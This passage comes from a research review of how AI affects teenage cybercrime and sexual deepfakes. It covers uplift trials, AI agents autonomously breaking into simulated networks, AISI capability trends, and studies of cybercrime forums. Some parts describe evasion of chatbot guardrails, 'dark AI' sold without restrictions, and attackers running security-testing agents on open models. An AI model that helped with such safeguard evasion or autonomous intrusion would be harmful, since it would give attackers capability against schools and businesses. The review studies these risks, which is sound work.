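This was a natural test of what people do when a popular product lacks the usual limits, and the volume of images suggests that a great many people will make them if they already have the tool. Few of these users would have gone looking for a nudification app, which is a reason to think that the limits in mainstream chatbots normally prevent a lot of casual misuse. But the test has serious gaps. There is no comparable count from the weeks before or after, so nobody can say how much the missing limits added. Novelty and Musk's own posts probably drew in some users.

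It is also unclear how many of the users were teenagers. In Thorn's latest survey, only 8 per cent of the minors who had used a chatbot had used Grok, which is about 5 per cent of all minors. But 27 per cent of teenagers used X every day, so many could have seen what Grok was being used for and tried it.

Thorn and Common Sense Media both happened to finish questioning teenagers less than a month before the episode began, so there is a good baseline. If Thorn repeats its question with a similar sample, a rise from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent would probably not be due to chance. A survey of that size could not distinguish a smaller increase from chance.

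### The law on images and on apps

In the United States, making a sexual deepfake of a minor is a serious crime even when the maker is also a minor. Steel explains that federal law covers pornographic AI images of people under 18 whether or not they show a real child, and that it makes no exception for pictures teenagers make of themselves or exchange by consent. Laird and colleagues note that the penalties can include prison and registration as a sex offender, regardless of the offender's age. Steel says that in practice prosecutors use their discretion to allow education or administrative measures in consensual cases. In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* also covers fakes that look like photographs.

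The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, extended federal criminal law to non-consensual AI-generated intimate images more generally, including those of adults such as teachers. It also requires social media companies to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request, according to Education Week (2026). This helps with images that stay online for months but does much less about the first day. Among the teenagers Common Sense Media asked about, the most common way of sharing AI sexual content was in social media stories that disappear, usually within 24 hours.

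The law is weaker on the apps. Steel finds gaps in how the United States and most of Europe regulate possessing or training tools that produce such images. In July 2026 Common Sense Media was still urging app stores to refuse nudification apps, and lawmakers to penalise the tools and platforms that generate and spread the images. A 14-year-old who uses such an app can therefore face more legal risk than the company that supplied it.

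### Lessons and restorative responses

Schools have mostly acted after an incident. Laird and colleagues found that 80 per cent of teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school said the school had addressed the threat in some way, compared with 38 per cent of other teachers. Only 35 per cent of teachers thought their school did a good job of teaching pupils about the harm in ways that would stop them sharing such images. Even fewer had received training on how to protect a victim's privacy (16 per cent) or how to talk to the families involved (9 per cent).

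Pupils give a similar account. In Common Sense Media's survey, 20 per cent of teenagers had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult, and 44 per cent said school had taught them nothing about identifying fake or AI-generated content. Even good lessons on spotting fakes might not prevent many offences, because a pupil who makes a deepfake already knows it is fake.

Steel argues that lessons should begin before age 13, because the youngest respondents used the tools at least as much as the oldest. The advice may be sound, but it is based on the survey with the least believable rates.

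Restorative responses, in which offenders face the people they harmed and try to make amends, could be a middle course between a suspension and a criminal record. Neither the Pennsylvania case nor the Almendralejo case tested this approach. The Pennsylvania boys heard from their victims, but at a sentencing hearing, and the classes in Almendralejo were educational. Some victims may also reasonably not want to meet the boy who made the pictures.

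Researchers could test lessons by introducing them in some schools a year before others, choosing the order at random. Because few pupils make deepfakes, the trial would have to be large and therefore expensive. To detect a fall in the share of makers from 2 per cent to 1, it would need about 2,300 pupils in each group, and considerably more to allow for pupils in the same school influencing one another. A smaller, cheaper trial could measure whether pupils share or report deepfakes they receive, since far more pupils receive these pictures than make them.

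## Experiments on whether AI makes novices more capable

Experiments can show what somebody could have done without AI, which criminal cases usually leave unclear. In trials with 2025 chatbots, beginners who had AI got somewhat further into a hacking task than beginners without it, but they were not clearly more likely to finish. By the spring of 2026, an AI agent could solve the same kind of task with almost no human help. Few participants in these experiments were under 18, as far as the researchers describe them, so applying the results to a 15-year-old takes some guesswork.

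### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. They give everyone the same task and compare the two groups. If 40 per cent of the people with AI finish and 30 per cent of the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than people who don't.

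An early study by Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), used a weaker design. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in hacking. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone got the AI second, practice, tiredness or an easier second set of challenges could have changed the results.

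### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Each attack required participants to follow a chain of steps from start to finish. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

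Most differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background.

The 18-point gain is the figure most likely to be quoted, but it is uncertain. If about half of the participants were novices, each group would have had roughly 39 of them, and chance alone can easily produce a gap of nearly 20 points between groups that small. The claim that novices gained more than technical people is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two such gaps.

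AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. For adolescents, this early help could matter more than the completion rates. Most teenagers who try hacking seem to give up early, and a chatbot that gets a curious 14-year-old through the first confusing hour might turn a passing interest into a hobby, legal or illegal.

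Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain in speed would be larger.

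Guardrails may also have held the results down. Half of the people with AI met a refusal at some point, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Companies have since changed their guardrails. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A repeat of RAND's trial with the newest chatbots might therefore involve both more capable models and more refusals.

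### A trial of simpler attacks

Almost everyone failed RAND's harder chains, so those chains could not reveal small gains. For *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight simple attacks that a script kiddie might attempt, and had experts check that each step was feasible. The researchers first tested ten models from mid-2025. Most wrote complete, working code, and their safeguards seldom stopped them.

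The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts, some with code from the models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the real gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than one and a half steps.

A second analysis, which treated each of the eight tasks as a separate experiment, was less conclusive. On average, a person with the code had about a 59 per cent chance of getting further than a person without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent. The code group did better in seven of the eight tasks, which is some evidence of an effect, but eight tasks are too few to establish one.

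Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Among people who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the best performers. Part of this gain could be regression to the mean. People who do badly on one attempt usually do better on the next without extra help, because bad luck tends not to repeat.

### The same challenges with an agent

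A month after publishing its trial, RAND published a follow-up that made the trial's results look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security and stepped in only when a process froze. In the original trial, nearly everyone had failed the harder challenges, including people with some security background who had a chatbot and eight hours.

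Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve such challenges. This is plausible, since a chatbot can explain the installation, but they inferred it from runs in which they operated the agent themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a frozen process. A 15-year-old might wait for an hour and then give up. In at least one run, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so the time and cost of that run were lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

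The break-ins by the man in Ethiopia, who left nearly all the work to his agents, point the same way.

### Why advice and action give such different results

A beginner using a chatbot still has to describe the problem, copy a suggested command, run it in the right place, read the output and decide whether it worked. If it didn't, they must describe what went wrong. An agent runs the command itself, reads the error message and tries again.

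Small chances of error compound over many steps. If an attack has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right nine times in ten, they would finish only about 35 per cent of the time. An AI agent that got each step right 99 times in 100 would finish about 90 per cent of the time. This compounding would also explain why novices with chatbots gained most at the start, when there had been fewer chances to go wrong.

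However, RAND's agent carried out tasks itself, while the trial's chatbots only gave advice, and it also ran on newer models. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, while the chatbots were the leading models of August 2025. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test old and new models both as chatbots and as agents. Some of the improvement must come from the newer models, because agents still failed many hacking challenges in a large competition in November 2025.

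### How much the user's skill still matters

That competition, run by the security training company Hack The Box, had 36 challenges and lasted three days. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. Even so, the AI teams solved only 43 per cent of the easiest challenges on average, while the human-only teams solved 19 per cent.

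AI's advantage was largest among weaker teams. Overall, teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times that of teams without it, but among the top 5 per cent the ratio was 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Weaker teams had trouble with their agents. Hack The Box reported in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. They may have been slower partly because they finished problems that equally weak human teams abandoned. The speed figures are also inconsistent. The company's report puts AI teams 43 per cent faster across all teams that solved at least one problem, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

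The competition probably exaggerates how much AI helps beginners. Teams chose whether to enter with an agent rather than being randomly assigned one, and people who can connect an agent to a competition platform are not complete novices. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some may have looked at one challenge and left. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of about 1.7.

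A later experiment suggests that an agent may need less expert direction than Hack The Box's results imply. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested an agent on 15 hacking challenges, with three attempts per challenge at each of four levels of written expert guidance. With the least guidance, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts. The longest guidance was about 61 times as long as the shortest, but more guidance brought no statistically significant improvement. With only 15 challenges, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Written guidance is also a poor substitute for a skilled user who notices when the agent is stuck.

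It is also unclear whether beginners who use agents become more skilled themselves. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate for almost a year as she tried hacking challenges with an agent. She found it easier to get started because the agent gave her an overview and a structure, which resembles RAND's onboarding effect. But she was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years' experience working with computer systems, so she was not a typical beginner.

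Schachner and Wachter also cite research in which people who used AI for a programming task that needed a new skill learned less and saved little time. Something similar could happen to young hackers. The men Martineau and colleagues interviewed had spent years teaching themselves, and they could keep hacking even if they lost a particular tool. A teenager who depends on an AI agent might do more damage at 15 but have fewer skills at 19 for either crime or a legal job.

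### What agents can do by themselves

AISI measures what the models can do with no novice involved. In one set of tests, it estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

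At the faster rate, the length of task that models can complete grows nearly fourfold in nine months, which is about how old RAND's chatbots were when the trial's results came out. Results from any uplift trial that takes this long will be about models that people have largely stopped using. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from the trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, which makes the estimates for the best models very uncertain.

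AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the number of completed runs for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

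| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin gives its median as 15.4 hours and $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI had switched off the public version's safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

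Real software is still harder in some respects. In tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to find new weaknesses in real products. It succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Teenagers seldom need to find new weaknesses, though, because many systems still have old ones that their owners have not fixed.

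In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models, which users can run without the developers' safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest. In attacks on whole simulated networks, it only matched the older Opus 4.5.

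OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the same gap held, open-weight models would catch up with it between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

Two biology studies from 2026 show how much AI's benefit to novices can depend on where the work takes place. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI and weapons of mass destruction, includes one in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

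In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a series of procedures used in making viruses. Four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core procedures, compared with five of those who had just the internet (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did get further. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells about six days sooner. But the chatbots often gave wrong answers on a step that required precise details, and they couldn't handle the equipment for participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Refusals are unlikely to explain the result, because Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters.

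The hacking trials with chatbots showed much the same pattern, in that people made more progress at the start but did not clearly finish more often. The agent results may not carry over to the laboratory. An agent can do almost everything in a hacking challenge because it happens on a computer, but a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. Crimes with a physical step, such as a fraud in which a money mule must withdraw cash, probably fall between the two.

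### From volunteers to real teenagers

The most obvious gap is in the participants' ages. Meta tested its own employees, and 81 per cent of those in the biology laboratory were undergraduates, some of whom may have been 18 or 19. RAND compared novices with technical people, not younger people with older ones. A 15-year-old may be worse than an adult at judging whether a chatbot's answer makes sense, but may also have spent far more time using chatbots.

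Researchers could study younger people without encouraging crime, because some already take part in legal hacking competitions. Schachner and Wachter note that many Austrian teams come from technical secondary schools. Organisers of a school competition could, with parental consent, give AI agents to a randomly chosen half of the teams and see whether beginners with agents solve more challenges than beginners without them. They could then run a second round without the agents to find out what each group had learned.

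Differences in motivation could make AI's uplift for teenagers larger or smaller than in the experiments. RAND's volunteers had eight hours for the challenges, while some young hackers keep trying for years. A teenager that determined might eventually succeed without AI, which would make the uplift small. AI is more likely to change the outcome for an impulsive teenager who would normally lose interest after 20 minutes. The surveys suggest that these impulsive teenagers far outnumber the determined ones.

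RAND's trial may overstate what AI adds, because its comparison group could not turn to a skilled friend or pay for a booter, as a real teenager can. Those alternatives may be one reason beginners on cybercrime forums seem to have gained little from chatbots.

The targets in these tests were easier than many real ones in that nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and that testing only offence leaves out how AI helps defenders. The results probably apply best to targets such as schools and small businesses, which, unlike banks, may have nobody watching at night, and which a teenager is also more likely to know personally.

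Cost is unlikely to stop many teenagers. RAND's whole set of challenges cost less than a video game, and AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. The need for a payment card may be a larger obstacle, since a 14-year-old may have to use a parent's and the police can get a name from the card.

An uplift trial cannot measure how many more people would attempt an attack because of AI. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers attempt one and 10 per cent succeed without AI. An uplift of 18 points would raise the success rate to 28 per cent and add 180 successes. If agents also made hacking look so easy that another 1,000 teenagers tried it, the newcomers would add 280 successes at the same rate, which is most of the total increase. But most teenagers who want to hack may already try, in which case there would be few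 newcomers.

Finally, volunteers in a trial have permission and face no punishment, so they have no reason to hide. A real attacker has to break in without being traced by the police. AISI notes that its simulated networks did not penalize setting off alerts, so a run counted as a success even if it would have alarmed a real security team. A beginner who does not understand what the agent is doing cannot easily tell what traces it leaves. Agents could therefore raise both the number of teenagers who break into something and the share who get caught, at least until agents become good at hiding those traces.

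## What cybercrime forums show about beginners and AI

People on cybercrime forums choose their own tools, so their discussions give some idea of how useful AI is for crime outside experiments. Up to mid-2026, beginners on these forums gained little from AI, and most of the benefit went to people who could already program. That autumn, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The forum research had ended by then, and neither the forum data nor the NCSC's reports record offenders' ages.

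### How researchers studied the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) carried out the broadest study so far, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They searched for AI-related words in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

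Two researchers read 3,203 of the discussions. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. A language model flagged the other 2,603 as being about programming or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model picked four-fifths of the sample, so the sample leans heavily towards people who were trying to write code with AI. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would give a wholly misleading picture of what forum members do. But the imbalance is useful for judging whether AI helps beginners to hack, because beginners who had succeeded would probably have said so in threads like these.

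The model also labelled 106 threads as cases of someone using AI to overcome a barrier, but the researchers found that such labels were almost always wrong. They give no count of their own, so their conclusions are judgements based on wide reading rather than on a success rate.

They later added threads up to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290, and read 575 of those.

### What beginners and skilled users gained

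Beginners were very interested in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no guardrails and being built for crime, and many asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products taught beginners to hack or helped them build working tools. The apparent developers of one well-known product withdrew it and admitted it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot.

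Beginners mostly kept using ready-made scripts, which other people sell, or give away once they become less effective. Somebody has usually tested these scripts already, but a beginner who asked a chatbot for a new one had to find out whether it worked and what to do if it didn't. So until at least the end of 2025, writing an attack tool with AI probably took more skill than using a ready-made one.

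People who could already program benefited more from AI. They broke a task into ordinary steps and had a chatbot write the code or explain an error, which saved them time searching the web. Much of this work was for legitimate jobs or hobbies, and checking the code took up some of the time they saved. One user advised that "you need to have a basic level of how code works", because otherwise you cannot tell which part has broken.

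Guardrails also hindered misuse. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which were slower and generally much worse at the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even guardrails that people can evade add enough trouble and cost to hold back large-scale misuse. The complaints are more persuasive evidence than a company's own tests would be, because forum members had no reason to flatter the companies.

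Newcomers wanted to belong to a group and share its interests as much as they wanted to learn, and many disliked talking to a machine instead. Some members objected when others began posting text written by chatbots. One wrote, "I come here for human interaction" (the researchers altered the quotation to protect the user).

In 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, as the legitimate software industry was doing. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others finished software with AI but could not make money from it. Some discussed AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and running fake accounts.

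*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a smaller study of more than 160 forum conversations, reached similar conclusions. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, contributors stressed that turning AI-written code fragments into working malicious software takes expertise. Some people posted offers to help set up AI models for an hourly fee, which suggests that many others could not do it alone.

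### AI on a fraud forum

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) cover fraud in more detail. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on the dark-web forum Dread. They sorted the communities by the part of a fraud they deal with, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds.

Only 0.30 per cent of the posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62 per cent of those mentions were in the hacking community.

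| Part of the fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of that part's content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical tools (the hacking community) | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions averaged 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release and about 29 a month after it. Growth in the forum could explain some of that increase. The search terms were mostly product names and technical phrases and did not include the word "AI", so the true share is probably higher than 0.30 per cent. Even if the researchers missed two-thirds of the mentions, the share would be only about 0.9 per cent.

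Sundriyal and colleagues say their findings only partly support the usual account that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. Even partial support may be an overstatement, since they counted how often people mentioned AI and did not measure whether it helped anyone. The near-absence of AI from discussions of banks and laundering is more informative, because it fits the idea that chatbots help little with the parts of a fraud that need bank accounts and money mules.

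Beginners are also hard to see in this kind of data. Fewer than 9 per cent of Dread's accounts wrote 48 per cent of the content. The other accounts typically posted twice and were active for less than a day. A 15-year-old who asked one question, solved the problem with a chatbot and never came back would look the same as one who gave up.

### Whether skill was ever the main barrier

Hughes and colleagues explain their results partly by arguing that technical skill matters only marginally in today's cybercrime. They say most offenders use scripts, stolen data and services that others have made, and that the harder work is finding customers, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into cash. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* similarly describes most cybercriminals as lacking the skills or resources to innovate. If this is right, AI that writes code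 removes an obstacle that held back few offenders.

The explanation works well for booters and for most fraud. It also fits Scattered Spider's reliance on persuasion.

But forum members are a poor group for testing whether a lack of skill keeps beginners out, because they have already found a way in. Someone who tried to hack at 13, found it too hard and gave up is not posting there. The skill required could keep out most curious teenagers and still look unimportant among forum members.

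Skill also matters more for some offences than others. Ready-made tools can handle common jobs, but breaking into a particular school or company may mean adapting several of them. AI has clearly removed a skill barrier for sexual deepfakes, which one forum seller was still offering for $1 each in 2023. In workshops held for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 experts on child safety, harassment, scams, extremism and elections said that AI lowers the barrier to making harmful content. This doesn't contradict the forum research, because making a fake picture is a very different task from breaking into a network.

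Another explanation is that the AI of 2023 to 2025 was not good enough to help beginners much. This fits the forum data just as well as the explanation that skill was never the obstacle. As AI improves, beginners should start to succeed if weak AI was the obstacle, but few new offenders should appear if lack of skill was never what stopped them.

### Better agents and the attacks of autumn 2026

RAND's retest supports the second explanation, because by the spring of 2026 an agent was good enough, at least against undefended targets with a known solution. But Hughes and colleagues kept reading the forums until July and still found newcomers complaining.

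Part of the reason may be that forum members wanted something different. They were mostly trying to build software that would earn money, and such software has to keep working and attract customers. A few months is also a short time for a new method to spread.

The forums may also have become a worse place to look for evidence of AI's effect. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, people would be selling AI tools and guides on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. That reasoning works less well for agents than for booters, because booter customers needed someone to run the service for them, whereas anyone can subscribe to an agent from an ordinary company. Hughes and colleagues found that members who asked for certain AI-driven bots were generally told to use the companies' own products. They also acknowledge that activity may have moved to Discord,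 Telegram and YouTube. Forum members complain of an ageing user base, so teenagers could be among the people the forums are losing.

On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that this was still the case on 3 November. Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported such a rise, beginning in September. Attacks can take weeks to come to light, so the rise may already have been under way when the earlier reports were published.

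Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were taking agent software designed for authorised security tests and running it with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked quickly and tried everything, but they exploited only known weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought organisations could have prevented nearly all of these attacks through good security practice. The published accounts include no figure for the rise in AI-driven attacks.

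The mention of capable open models contrasts with the forum findings, in which Hughes and colleagues saw guardrails working partly because the alternatives were poor. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models were much better by June 2026. Guardrails on commercial models may therefore have become less effective shortly before the attacks increased, though the timing could be a coincidence.

None of this shows that beginners were responsible. The NCSC said the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, which suggests that existing offenders were working faster. An attacker who becomes about 16 times faster, as the South Korean suspect did, adds as many break-ins as 15 newcomers working at his old pace. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

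Some attacks look simple enough for a beginner to have carried out. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an agent to find a way in, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the attack, was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. The Argentine attacker's instructions were very basic, but they don't show that the attacker was a beginner, because an expert in a hurry might have written the same ones.

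The forum research therefore describes beginners well up to about the end of 2025 and less well after that. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) is another reason not to extend the forum findings to the present. The best evidence on whether beginners are now succeeding would be a count of separate attackers, including how many have no earlier record of hacking.

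### What AI replaces at each stage

AI changes some stages of a young hacker's development more than others. The last column of the table combines the forum findings with the interviews, experiments and cases. It is an informed guess, because few of those sources followed young people learning to hack with AI.

| Stage | What young hackers relied on before | What AI replaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
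| First interest in computers | Practice, and occasionally a relative | A teacher |
| Changing games and writing cheats | Other players and cheat websites | A teacher, or the tool itself |
| Knocking opponents offline | Booters | Nothing |
| Learning how attacks work | Videos and forums | A teacher |
| Breaking into a chosen target | Long practice or a skilled friend | A skilled friend |
| Winning respect | An audience on forums and in chat groups | Nothing |
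| Making money | Buyers, accomplices and money mules | Mostly nothing, though it can write a fraudster's messages |
| Moving into legal work | Training and a first job | A teacher |

With game cheats, using AI in place of a teacher and using it in place of a tool have opposite effects on learning. A child who asks a chatbot to explain how a cheat works may learn to program faster, while one who asks it to write the cheat gets the advantage in the game but learns very little. Forum members also worry about adults failing to learn, and one warned that relying on AI for routine code quickly weakens a programmer's skills.

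AI has been less useful for learning how attacks work than it should be in theory. A chatbot can answer questions that a video doesn't cover, and RAND's first trial suggests that this helps people get started. But the forum members who did best with AI already knew what to ask. AI is probably a better substitute for the first few videos a beginner watches than for an experienced member who points out that the beginner is attempting the wrong thing.

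The break-in is the stage that has changed most. A teenager who wanted to get into a particular network used to need years of practice or a friend with that experience. An agent can now do much of what the friend did, and the teenager doesn't have to impress anyone to get its help. The Japanese teenagers in the Kaikatsu Club case had a more skilled person in the group, while the man in Ethiopia apparently had only his agents.

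Using AI does not in itself earn respect, and it may make respect harder to earn. On the forums most focused on programming, using AI to write code is still controversial, and some members claim they can recognise it. A teenager who wants to be admired for skill therefore has a reason to learn to code properly, or at least to hide the use of AI. In groups that care mainly about results, attacking a famous victim would probably impress people regardless of how the attacker got in.

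The Dread data suggest that AI has barely affected the final steps of making money from cybercrime. Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers, according to Help Net Security. Hughes and colleagues found people using it in romance scams. Even in these scams, forum members described a lot of manual work and small returns for most people.

Legal work is the one stage where AI could both help and hinder young hackers. A chatbot is a cheap tutor for someone who cannot afford a course. But from mid-2025, forum members increasingly complained that AI was taking programming jobs, and later that freelance work was becoming scarce. If companies hire fewer beginners, young hackers lose one of the better-known ways out of cybercrime. The forum members have other reasons for not getting work, so their complaints are only weak evidence about the job market.

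### Fewer recruiters, and fewer warning signs

A teenager who can learn to hack and carry out attacks without a forum would probably meet fewer criminals, though researchers have not observed this. The benefit might come more from avoiding friends who make crime seem normal than from avoiding recruiters, whom the National Crime Agency did not consider a major route into hacking in 2022.

The same teenager would also be harder to notice. Someone who learns slowly leaves signs, such as questions on a forum, a payment to a booter or a clumsy attempt on the school network. Each gives a parent, teacher or police officer a chance to step in while the harm is small. Someone who goes from curiosity to a serious break-in within a few weeks might not be noticed until the break-in. An AI company might have a record of the conversations, but a parent would not see it.

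Learning faster also gives beginners less time to lose interest. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of curious teenagers give up each month. If learning to break into a network takes 18 months, only 15 out of 100 will still be trying at the end. If an AI agent cuts that to two months, 81 will remain. More than five times as many would become able to do harm, even though AI had made none of them keener. The increase in actual harm would probably be smaller, because the additional teenagers would be less committed and many might try once and stop.

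Beginners would also have less time to learn the law. Over 18 months, a teenager may hear about an arrest or sit through a school lesson on hacking. Forums are an unreliable source of legal information, given how many booters claim to be legal. A chatbot could do better in ten seconds by refusing a request and explaining why, but only if the teenager uses a model that refuses.

How much of this happens depends on why teenagers join forums. Those who want company will probably still go there, so they will still meet the bad influences and the people watching for trouble. The change would be larger among solitary teenagers, who used forums mainly to get answers. Police and researchers could check this by asking young offenders whether they had spoken to another hacker before their first offence. If more of them say no over time, AI may be replacing forums as well as videos.

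## Field tests of warnings, takedowns and other deterrents

Most field tests of deterrents against hacking concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, because researchers can count these attacks without waiting for victims to report them. After police seize a group of these sites, attacks fall by 10% to 40% but recover within weeks or a few months. A British campaign of legal warnings in search results cost a few thousand pounds and seemed to work at least as well. Similar campaigns in six other countries gave no clear result.

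These studies did not record offenders' ages. However, booter attacks rise in school holidays, and police believe that most customers are minors.

### How to isolate the effect of a police action

Booters often bounce traffic off other people's badly configured servers, which hides where an attack comes from. Researchers at the University of Cambridge run decoys that imitate such servers and record whom a booter is attacking when it tries to use one. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed these records along with the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers.

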